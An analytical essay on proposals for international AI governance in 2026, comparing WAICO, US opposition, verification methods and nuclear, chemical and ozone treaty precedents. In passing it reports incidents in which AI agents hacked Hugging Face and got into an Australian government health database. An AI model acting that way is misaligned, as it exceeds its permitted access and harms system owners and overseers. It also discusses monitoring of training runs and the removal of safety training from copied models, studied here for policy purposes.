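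A country that can download a model's weights for free still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which even at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Countries that cannot afford such hardware would have to use smaller models or rent computing power abroad. The WAICO agreement contains no promise of computing power for them, and the UN's proposed fund has yet to open.

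### Huang's stronger organisation

Eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposed a much more powerful WAICO. Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) starts from China's 2025 proposal and proposes a treaty body with an explicit dual mandate of "enabling innovation while constraining harm".

To manage risk, the organisation would set binding standards for high-risk civilian AI, including safety tests, and monitor whether members complied. Standing committees of specialists would draft the standards, and a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility would provide technical capacity. An advisory council would give equal voice to governments, developers and the communities that AI affects. Huang would leave military AI to separate treaties.

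To widen access, advanced members would pay into a Technology Transfer Fund, and members would jointly run a pool of computing power. Developers of high-risk systems built with public money would have to share technology as a condition of their licences.

| | WAICO as signed | Huang's WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Members align their rules and technical standards | Binding standards for high-risk civilian AI |
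| Checking | No inspection power in Magliveras's account | Compliance monitoring and a model evaluation facility |
| Technology | Matching of supply and demand, open-source cooperation | Technology transfer fund and licence conditions |
| Computing power | No commitment to provide any | A shared pool |
| Money | Annual contributions, project income, approved donations | Contributions to the fund from advanced members |
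| Loss of benefits for unsafe behaviour | None in Magliveras's account | Not specified |

The last row shows a gap in both designs. Huang wants the organisation to enforce its decisions, but does not propose that members who break the rules lose access to the fund or the pool. To make the treaty easier to negotiate, Huang would begin with a general convention and add protocols as members agreed on them. The compute consortium and the evaluation facility would have separate protocols. Unless the convention tied these together, a state could get computing time under the first without having its models tested under the second.

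The licence conditions would also miss most frontier systems, because private investors pay for them. With the present membership, almost all the duties would fall on China, the only member whose companies train models near the frontier. It would be both the main donor and the main subject of inspection. Huang argues that equal votes would give Global South states leverage over the advanced ones. That leverage may be why China preferred a less demanding agreement.

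### Chinese standards and dependence

Critics fear that WAICO will make its members dependent on China. SESEC compares it to China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether its open structure will lead to genuine pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Chatham House sees a Chinese strategy to win over the Global South and use its support to set international norms.

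WAICO could have this effect without forcing anyone. Suppose Zambia asks WAICO's matching platform for help with a public data centre. Most of the suppliers are Chinese, because few other members have much to sell. The engineers have trained on Chinese models, and the members' shared technical standards fit Chinese equipment. Each choice may be the cheapest at the time. Ten years later, changing supplier would mean replacing hardware, rewriting software and retraining staff.

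Members and Chinese scholars answer that the existing system is more one-sided. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026), published on a Chinese news site, the Pakistani columnist Hasan Muhammad argues that unilateral governance is giving way to "something more representative". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, believes WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. The RCC, a regional communications body with six member states in WAICO, is attracted by rules that also take account of countries still building their digital capacity (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Members also remain free to work with others, so Zambia could still buy American cloud services.

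This reply is strongest on open weights. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can alter it and keep using it even if it quarrels with Beijing, whereas an American company can close the ministry's account. But the ministry would still depend on China for the next version. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download their model weights. China could restrict those downloads for its own security or commercial reasons, and WAICO's agreement to encourage an open-source ecosystem would probably not stop it.

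## The case against any global body

The fifth camp would create none of these organisations. Some of its members think a global body would hold back the countries that are best at developing AI. Others think it could not do the job, because inspectors cannot weigh software as they can plutonium. The US government belongs to this camp and relies mainly on the first argument.

### The American refusal

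In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The government has held this position since. At a New Delhi summit in February 2026, its delegation presented rejecting global governance as a route to "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He rejected it again in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects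 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump's main reason is the race with China. He says that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). This is a reasonable objection to a cap on training, because the country behind could keep improving until it reached the cap. It is a weaker objection to requiring both countries to test their models before release. That rule would favour China only if China could break it unnoticed, so the political argument depends partly on whether verification works.

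Trump also expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and does not want to stifle its growth. His officials have doubted that the dangers are large enough to need global rules. In 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two incidents have made those doubts harder to maintain. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and on the day of the Security Council's September meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation). Neither incident threatened human survival, but in both a leading company failed to control its own system.

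The United States also has a commercial reason to oppose a global body. As CSIS explains, an executive order of July 2025 treats the worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models as a way to keep the country dominant. A global body with its own standards would hinder that adoption. Kratsios offers partners "sovereign AI ecosystems" built on American infrastructure, but their sovereignty would be limited because the supplier could still cut them off.

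The US government has also considered pressuring countries that might join China's organisation, WAICO. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026, warning them against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name WAICO or China, but ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) describes WAICO as the obvious target. In mid-August the letter was still undated and unsent, so it is weak evidence of actual pressure. But if the United States did force countries to choose, smaller ones could no longer use competition between two suppliers to get better terms.

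### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September and invited ministers to discuss frontier AI on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

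Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to tell one another about them (ABC News). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). National regulators could do most of this by agreement, without a new agency. Verification is the hardest to do that way, because someone would have to check the results in other countries.

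Both men said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. But ABC News points out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". A critic of regulation may conclude that the companies are less worried than they sound. It is at least as likely that competition makes voluntary restraint difficult, which is an argument for rules.

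Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI with the atom and urged countries to write common rules within the UN and create a global governance mechanism. Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted humans to keep control of AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that talks should proceed by consensus (Xinhua). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and promoted open-source models (AsiaOne).

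Kratsios replied for the United States that worry about control was no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure, and he invited allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology". The United States and Russia can both veto Council decisions, so the Council is unlikely to create an AI agency while they hold these views. Other governments could create one by treaty, but without the United States the agency would have no authority over most of the leading companies.

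### Britain's route through the G20

Britain wants global standards but has not asked for a new organisation to enforce them. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would use the role to seek one set of global principles and standards (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)). He said Britain could be an "honest broker", citing its ties with the United States, Europe and China, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Norway and Finland had launched a similar appeal for international control of AI the day before, and more than 20 countries joined it, including Germany and Canada.

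Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
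- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

His reason for urgency was a letter from Britain's national testing body, the AI Security Institute. In the passages he read to MPs, published in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute says companies are using AI to build their next models. It believes, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute will publish details of possible standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and the government will announce its full priorities afterwards (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

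The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain could work through it without waiting for a treaty. But the G20 normally works by consensus and has no inspectors. Burnham called his principles "global guardrails", using a word he attributed to Trump. Trump may accept the word, but accepting independent checks on American companies would be a much greater concession.

### What opponents would use instead

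Under national law, a government can search a company's offices, fine it and stop it from selling a product. An international agency could do these things only where governments let it. Good laws in the United States and China would cover most frontier AI. Other countries would have to trust that both governments enforced their laws, including against companies working for their own armed forces.

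*A US-led standards body.* In the summer of 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three want outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also want a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. All three would exempt less powerful models. They disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

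An American certification body could act sooner than a global one and would have authority over the companies that matter most. It could also influence foreign developers if certification were required to sell in the United States. But China has no reason to accept American certification for models it uses at home or gives away. The heads of three leading companies also have an interest in rules that their companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

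*Exports to allies.* The US government would spread AI by selling it. Its main grouping for this is Pax Silica, a coalition on the supply chain for chips and AI that began in December 2025 with seven members and had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ChinaTechNews.com). The State Department opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks but is willing to coordinate with allies on some security threats. Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, sees "potential benefits" in such coordination, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Countries that can pay would get good technology without years of negotiation. Poor countries would depend on subsidies, and a buyer's standing with the US government might matter more than its safety record.

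*Direct talks with China.* In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News reported that they also agreed to set up a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

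A safety channel is worth having because it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. Before the September meeting, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" and that it would be enough for the leaders to acknowledge that AI endangered both countries (ABC News). The leaders have since gone slightly further than that acknowledgement.

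Going much further will be hard while each side tries to weaken the other. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip sales to slow China down, but he also says that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". The Chinese foreign ministry responded to his essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". American officials accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models. A deal between the two powers is still easier to imagine than one among 190 countries, but the other countries would have no part in writing it.

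### Five differences between AI and nuclear material

Opponents of a global body start their technical case with at least five reasons why the methods that work for controlling uranium and plutonium would fail for AI.

Nuclear inspectors can measure how much material is missing and whether that amount is dangerous, but nobody can say how many gigabytes of software are dangerous. At each nuclear plant, inspectors take the amount of material present at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what remains. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

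But nuclear accounting is less exact than this suggests. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by as much as 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and people on site.

Computing can also be counted. The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of its capacity in use, and the running time. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run at Belfield's proposed threshold of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 such chips, which would draw tens of megawatts and be hard to hide.

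But this number measures computing power rather than danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, 4,000 chips would be enough to produce the same ability after three years. An agency could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have many more sites to watch.

*Suppliers can withhold nuclear material more easily than the inputs to AI.* Few ordinary customers need plutonium, but banks, hospitals and universities all have uses for AI chips. Data and knowledge of training methods are even harder to withhold. Supporters of control reply that advanced chips come from a small industry. Five jurisdictions control the critical steps in making them, fewer than the number of countries that mine uranium. For now, this gives exporters real power over who can train the largest models. That power will shrink as China's chip industry improves, and it does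 not cover chips that buyers already have.

*Software is easy to copy.* Unlike plutonium, a model can be stolen while the original stays where it is. Open-weight models spread even faster. ChinaTechNews.com cites a Hugging Face count of more than 300,000 new versions that developers have made of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. No inspector could keep track of them all. An agency would have to act before release, while a model was still on its developer's computers. It might have some time, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, but it would permanently lose control of any model that was released or stolen.

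*Private companies lead in AI.* States led the early nuclear programmes, and an agency that deals with states may find it hard to govern companies that move quickly and guard their trade secrets. This is the weakest of the five objections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers all peaceful nuclear activities on a country's territory, whoever owns them, and the IAEA has long inspected privately owned power stations. A government can make its companies admit inspectors if it wants to. Companies may lobby against this, but in 2026 several of their leaders were asking for outside testing.

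*AI changes faster than treaties do.* More than sixteen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the entry into force of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while frontier models become outdated within months. Diplomats can partly solve this by putting technical details in an annex that is easier to change, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. After an attack with the nerve agent Novichok in England in March 2018, member states added that family of chemicals to the convention's list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Twenty-seven months from attack to rule change was fast for a treaty, but AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. An AI agency would need the power to change its thresholds without a vote by its members, and governments would be reluctant to grant that power.

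Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, adds a political difference. Governments founded the IAEA after everyone had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will cause a comparable catastrophe.

### What verification could show in 2026

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI would be "practically impossible". He said that states keep their most advanced work secret, AI has a vast number of users, and people can build it into all kinds of civilian and military systems. He is probably right about a comprehensive ban, but most proposals for an agency are much narrower and would check only the largest training runs.

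| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how much power it uses | What the chips are computing |
| Sales records and physical counts of chips | Who bought the chips and whether they are still there | Whether the owner has other, unrecorded chips |
| Monitoring of how chips work together | Signs of a long, large training run | What the model is learning, or whether the operator has disguised the work |
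| Signed records produced by the chips | In principle, how much computing a declared run used | Anything reliable, if someone has tampered with the hardware |
| Tests of a finished model | That the model can do a particular dangerous thing | That it cannot do so with better prompts or further training |
| Experts working inside a company | How staff build, test and guard their models | Work that the company keeps from them |

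The fourth method is still mostly hypothetical because suitable chips are not ready. The last one depends heavily on what a company allows. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, but the British MP Liam Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in one evaluator's report (Byrne). Some redactions protect real trade secrets, but outsiders cannot easily tell which ones do, and rival governments would be even less inclined to trust a company's explanation.

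Together, these methods would probably expose an undeclared data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they would not reliably detect a small team that had removed the safety training from a copied model. An agreement on the largest training runs could therefore be verified fairly well in 2026 if the countries involved admitted inspectors, but a ban on dangerous uses of AI could not.

Opponents can accept all this and still see no need for a global agency. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, each checked the other with its own satellites. The United States and China could do the same for data centres. But satellites would reveal little about what was happening inside the data centres, and most other countries could not check anything themselves.

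### Four nuclear cases

Both camps also cite the record of existing inspectorates. Wasil stresses how much the IAEA depends on governments for enforcement. The agency's four best-known cases had very different outcomes.

In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites during the 1980s and missed a large secret weapons programme. They uncovered and dismantled it only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and found no such programme either. The inspectors were right once they had enough access, but they could not make a great power accept their findings.

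North Korea shows that good measurements can reveal a violation without stopping it. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from the country's facilities and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the agency's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme for several years but then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the agency had detected the problem.

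Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, before the IAEA had acted against it. IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium even though Syria had cleared away the building. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

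Iran's case is the longest. After Iranian dissidents revealed secret facilities in 2002, the agency investigated and the Board referred the matter to the Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions helped bring about a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Iran was keeping to the main limits when Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and it began to exceed them the following year. Wasil wrote in 2024 that the deal had not fully dissolved, but it has since collapsed.

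On 12 June 2025 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and UN sanctions returned in September. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In September 2026 CBS News was reporting on an Iran war and talks over the Strait of Hormuz.

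Opponents of a global AI body can point out that nuclear inspections did not stop North Korea from building a bomb or prevent a war over Iran's nuclear programme. Supporters can answer that the International Atomic Energy Agency usually knew more when it had access, and that the Iran deal limited enrichment until the United States left it. This record supports an AI agency whose main job is to find out what is happening, but it gives much less reason to expect that the agency could stop a determined state.

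### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger rights of inspection than the IAEA. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which may begin after only 12 hours' notice. No member had used this right by 2024, probably because a false accusation would be embarrassing and might provoke an accusation in return. An AI agency might likewise have strong formal powers that its members were reluctant to use.

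Nevertheless, by July 2023 the organisation's inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. This included about 1,300 tonnes from Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but its ally Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council (Wasil).

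Russia itself has faced even fewer consequences from the organisation. In 2024 the US government determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and it imposed sanctions. When Wasil wrote that November, the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the alleged violations. Russia had failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in 2023, but it remained a member of the OPCW.

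This is the most discouraging part of the record for AI. Syria could break the rules because a permanent member of the Security Council protected it, and Russia could protect itself. The United States and China, where almost all frontier AI comes from, are both permanent members. An agency that relied on the Council for enforcement could not punish either country without that country's consent.

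## Do shared benefits buy restraint?

If an agency cannot count on the Security Council to punish violators, it has to rely on benefits it can give and take away. Conditional access to a benefit can change what a state does only if the state values the benefit, has no other way to get it, expects to lose it if the agency catches it cheating, and trusts the supplier to deliver as long as the state obeys the rules.

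The last two are hard to combine. A supplier that cuts customers off easily will frighten honest members as well as cheats, and the honest members may start looking for another supplier.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let b be the yearly value of the benefit to a state, c the yearly cost of restraint, and o the outside option, meaning the value of what the state can obtain without joining. The state joins if

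b − c > o

Once it has joined, it may be tempted to cheat. Let p be the chance of detection, L the loss if the agency catches it, and g the gain from cheating. The state keeps its word if

p × L > g

Suppose a middle-income country values an agency's computing time and AI models at $100 million a year, and restraint costs it $20 million a year. It joins because membership is worth $80 million a year after costs, while it could get only $30 million worth of AI a year on its own. If the agency catches it cheating, it loses access for three years. It could replace $30 million of the benefits each year, so it would lose $70 million a year, or $210 million in total. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected loss is $84 million, so a secret project worth $60 million to the government is not worth the risk.

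Now suppose a good free model raises the outside option to $70 million. Joining still pays, because $80 million is more than $70 million. But expulsion would cost only $30 million a year, and the expected loss from cheating falls to $36 million, so the country joins, takes the benefits and cheats. If the outside option rises to $85 million, a country that means to keep its word has no reason to join at all.

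| Case | b | o | b − c | Joins? | p × L | Keeps its word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce benefit | 100 | 30 | 80 | Yes | 84 | Yes |
| Close substitute | 100 | 70 | 80 | Yes | 36 | No |
| Closer substitute | 100 | 85 | 80 | No | – | – |
| Unreliable supplier | 70 | 30 | 50 | Yes | 48 | No |
| Close substitute, but members limit trade with outsiders | 100 | 40 | 80 | Yes | 72 | Yes |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars. In every case c is 20, g is 60 and p is 40%.)

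With these numbers, the country keeps its word only if its outside option is worth less than $50 million, but it joins if the option is worth less than $80 million. Between those two values, the country is a member that the agency cannot control. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that the benefits are persuading countries to show restraint.

In the fourth case, the country thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplier will fail to deliver, so it values the promise at only $70 million. That makes cheating worthwhile, even though nothing else has changed. In the last case, members limit trade with non-members, which makes being outside the agreement less attractive, and the country keeps its word again.

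Real governments cannot price these things so neatly, and they also care about prestige, their neighbours and their own security.

### A substitute three months behind

Open-weight models are the main reason to expect a high outside option. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows every day until a better open model comes out.

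Several earlier open models were two to six months behind when they came out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its own index. But well-known tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. AI companies may also have had stronger models that they had not released, as Raschka points out.

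Even a lag of ten months would leave most governments with a very good substitute for a frontier model. A health ministry that wants to translate leaflets or summarise patient records would gain little from a model a few months newer. A national cybersecurity centre might gain a lot, because attackers could be using the newer model. An agency that offered only access to frontier models would therefore have some influence over the cybersecurity centre and almost none over the health ministry.

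Computing power is harder to replace than models, and a country needs it even to run a free model. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas between six and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. So an agency that supplied computing time would have more leverage than one that supplied models, at least until China exports large numbers of competitive chips.

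Governments can also change the outside option. If China restricted downloads of its best models, as Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed, the gap between members and outsiders would widen without any action by the international agency. Faster progress would also widen the gap, because a three-month lag would then mean a larger difference in ability.

### Did the nuclear bargain work?

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty have pursued nuclear weapons much less often than countries that did not. But the countries with no interest in the bomb were the most willing to join, so a simple comparison would overstate the treaty's effect.

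Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, paired members with non-members that looked similar in that and other respects, and compared how often each group sought nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, almost six times the 1.14% chance for a member.

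This is probably the best statistical estimate available, but it isn't conclusive. Governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had quite different intentions. CSIS adds that this hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

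Their estimate also covers the whole treaty, including inspections and diplomatic pressure as well as help with nuclear energy. Understanding what the benefits contributed requires looking at why states joined. In *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, Herzog (2025) finds five kinds of explanation in the research: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics.

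Security seems to have mattered more than aid. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, studied how quickly countries ratified the treaty. Outside Latin America, an American or Soviet promise of defence raised a country's rate of ratification by 71%. A large increase in American aid (one standard deviation above the average) raised it by only 4%. A long-running rivalry with a neighbour lowered it by 41%. The study measured general economic and military aid, so these figures do not show that reactors and fuel were unimportant. But they suggest that money alone would not have persuaded a country that felt threatened.

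Verdier explains this with a model in which a uniform offer is easy to negotiate but wasteful, because winning over the most reluctant state means offering every state as much as that one demands. The founders waste less if they offer everyone a modest treaty, add private deals for the states that need more persuasion, and penalise the few that still refuse. An AI agency that offered every state the same set of benefits would probably face the same problem, and the private deals would come from its powerful members rather than from the agency.

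Verdier's history of the suppliers also fits the idea of an outside option. After 1977 the main nuclear exporters stopped coordinating. The United States, Canada and Australia wanted strict conditions, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell sensitive nuclear plants. Between 1977 and 1991, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the periods before and after. Competition among suppliers is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but many of the most willing countries had already joined by 1977. The end of the Cold War also helps to explain the recovery.

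### Three countries that joined under pressure

*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses declassified documents to trace how suppliers pressed Italy, Japan and South Korea to ratify. Until 1974 the United States had not tried very hard. President Richard Nixon had ordered no arm-twisting, and in 1972 he privately told Japan's prime minister that Japan "might take its time", so that its potential enemies would worry. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, the United States and Canada changed their policies.

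*Italy* wanted Canadian uranium and American credit for new power stations. When Canada's prime minister visited Rome in March 1975, his government promised only that it would seriously consider the uranium request once Italy had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials hinted that credit might also depend on ratification. Italy ratified the treaty on 2 May. Its prime minister, Aldo Moro, said that the countries selling it uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

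*Japan* shows how an exception for one country weakens another's incentive to join the treaty. In June 1974 the United States announced plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had joined. Japanese opponents of ratification at once cited these deals as proof that Japan could stay out and still buy fuel. Their argument weakened when the United States added stricter conditions to the deals and the main suppliers began meeting to coordinate their exports. Japan ratified in June 1976.

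South Korea had a secret plan to build nuclear weapons. In December 1974, Canada decided that it would sell South Korea a reactor only if the country ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Park Chung Hee had agreed by late February 1975, and South Korea ratified the treaty in April. Many scholars credit the ratification to a threat by the US Congress to hold up a loan, but O'Mahoney shows that the threat came in March, after Park had agreed.

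South Korea's weapons programme nevertheless continued until December 1976. The country had joined to get the reactor and then kept cheating, like the country in the model with a $70 million outside option, though for different reasons. Park feared that the United States would withdraw its protection, so a bomb was worth a great deal to him. He gave up the programme only after further American threats and a lack of technical progress. Verdier adds that the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. An AI agency could also threaten to cut off supplies, but it could not promise military protection.

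Other scholars doubt that nuclear trade depended much on membership. In 2009 research cited by O'Mahoney, Fuhrmann found that members were no more likely than non-members to receive civilian nuclear technology. O'Mahoney replies that statistics may miss threats that worked. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified before any supplier cut them off, so there was no refusal to record.

These two findings are compatible if suppliers put real pressure on a few important countries and otherwise sold to almost anyone. Coe and Vaynman (2015) similarly argue that the superpowers could coerce a few states only because most others complied willingly under a bargain. For AI, this suggests that shared benefits may bring in the many states with little to give up, so that governments can concentrate their pressure on the rest.

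### The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol

The most successful attempt to pay poorer countries for restraint aimed to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join, because they expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay rich countries for substitute chemicals.

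In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of working without the banned chemicals. If a factory has to change its machines to make refrigerators with a different coolant, the Fund pays for the change but not for the factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

Donors gave the Fund $240 million for its first three years. By the end of 2019 about 45 countries had paid in more than $4 billion, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Under the amended treaty, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" the rich countries providing the money and technology, so a donor that stopped paying would have weakened its own grounds for demanding that recipients comply.

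By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Developing countries ended almost all production and use of CFCs by their 2010 deadline, and the world has phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty bans. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it obeyed the same rules. A developing country that stayed out would therefore have lost its suppliers and some of its customers, as well as the Fund's grants. In the model, the Fund raised b and the trade limits lowered o.

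Nobody can say exactly how much the fund and the trade limits each contributed, because they took effect at almost the same time. China and India had asked for money and technology, and joined soon after they were promised both. But the economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's wide membership, and a fund alone would not have discouraged countries from continuing to sell CFCs to one another.

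The treaty also survived a serious case of cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Others soon traced between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, where the Fund had paid for the industry to close. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The scientists had detected the breach from monitoring stations outside China, without needing access to factories. This method would not work for dangerous AI training, which leaves no such trace in the air.

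CFCs differed from AI in other ways that made restraint easier. Chemical companies in rich countries had substitutes to sell, so they stood to gain from a ban. Rich countries had also agreed to cut their own use first. Most importantly, the Fund gave recipients a replacement for the dangerous product, whereas an AI agency might give them a version of the dangerous product.

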